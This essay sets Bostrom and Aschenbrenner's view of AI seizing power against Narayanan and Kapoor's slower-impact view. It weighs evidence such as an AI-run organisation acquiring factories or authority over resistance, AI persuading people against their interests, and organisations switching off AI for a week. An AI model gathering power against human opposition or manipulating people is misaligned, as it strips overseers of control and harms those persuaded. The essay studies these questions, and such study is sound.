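Nobody has seen AI take control of a country, but this is weak evidence that it won't happen, because Bostrom and Aschenbrenner would expect it only from systems well beyond human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a disappointing new model should not win people over to their view and that a breakthrough should not turn people against it. They expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly. They plan to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early-warning system for when agents become able to transform a field.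 The two views differ on what would happen after that.

The strongest evidence for Bostrom and Aschenbrenner's view would be an AI-run organisation that started with little and soon acquired factories, energy supplies or authority that others had tried to deny it. If everyone had welcomed its growth, that would show that AI was useful, but not that superior thinking could overcome resistance.

The critics' case would be strongest if AI far surpassed human experts at nearly all mental work for several years, but the countries and companies with the best systems still waited years for factories and permits and gained no more from determined opponents than before.

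Narayanan and Kapoor also predict, more narrowly, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that there was no evolutionary reason for humans to be the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human skill comes more from tools and training than from biology, and that AI will improve the tools.

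AI has raised more money for charity than professional canvassers, which is slight evidence against the prediction about persuasion, but giving away part of a small bonus is barely against the donor's interests. The prediction about forecasting is easier to test, because researchers can ask AI and human forecasters the same questions and score their answers. A large, lasting lead for AI would strengthen the case that it could anticipate opponents' actions, though its owner would still need the means to act on the forecasts.

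If an AI system gains power through delegation, the key indicator is whether organisations can still manage without it. A bank or an air force could test this by switching off its AI systems for a week and recording which work stopped.
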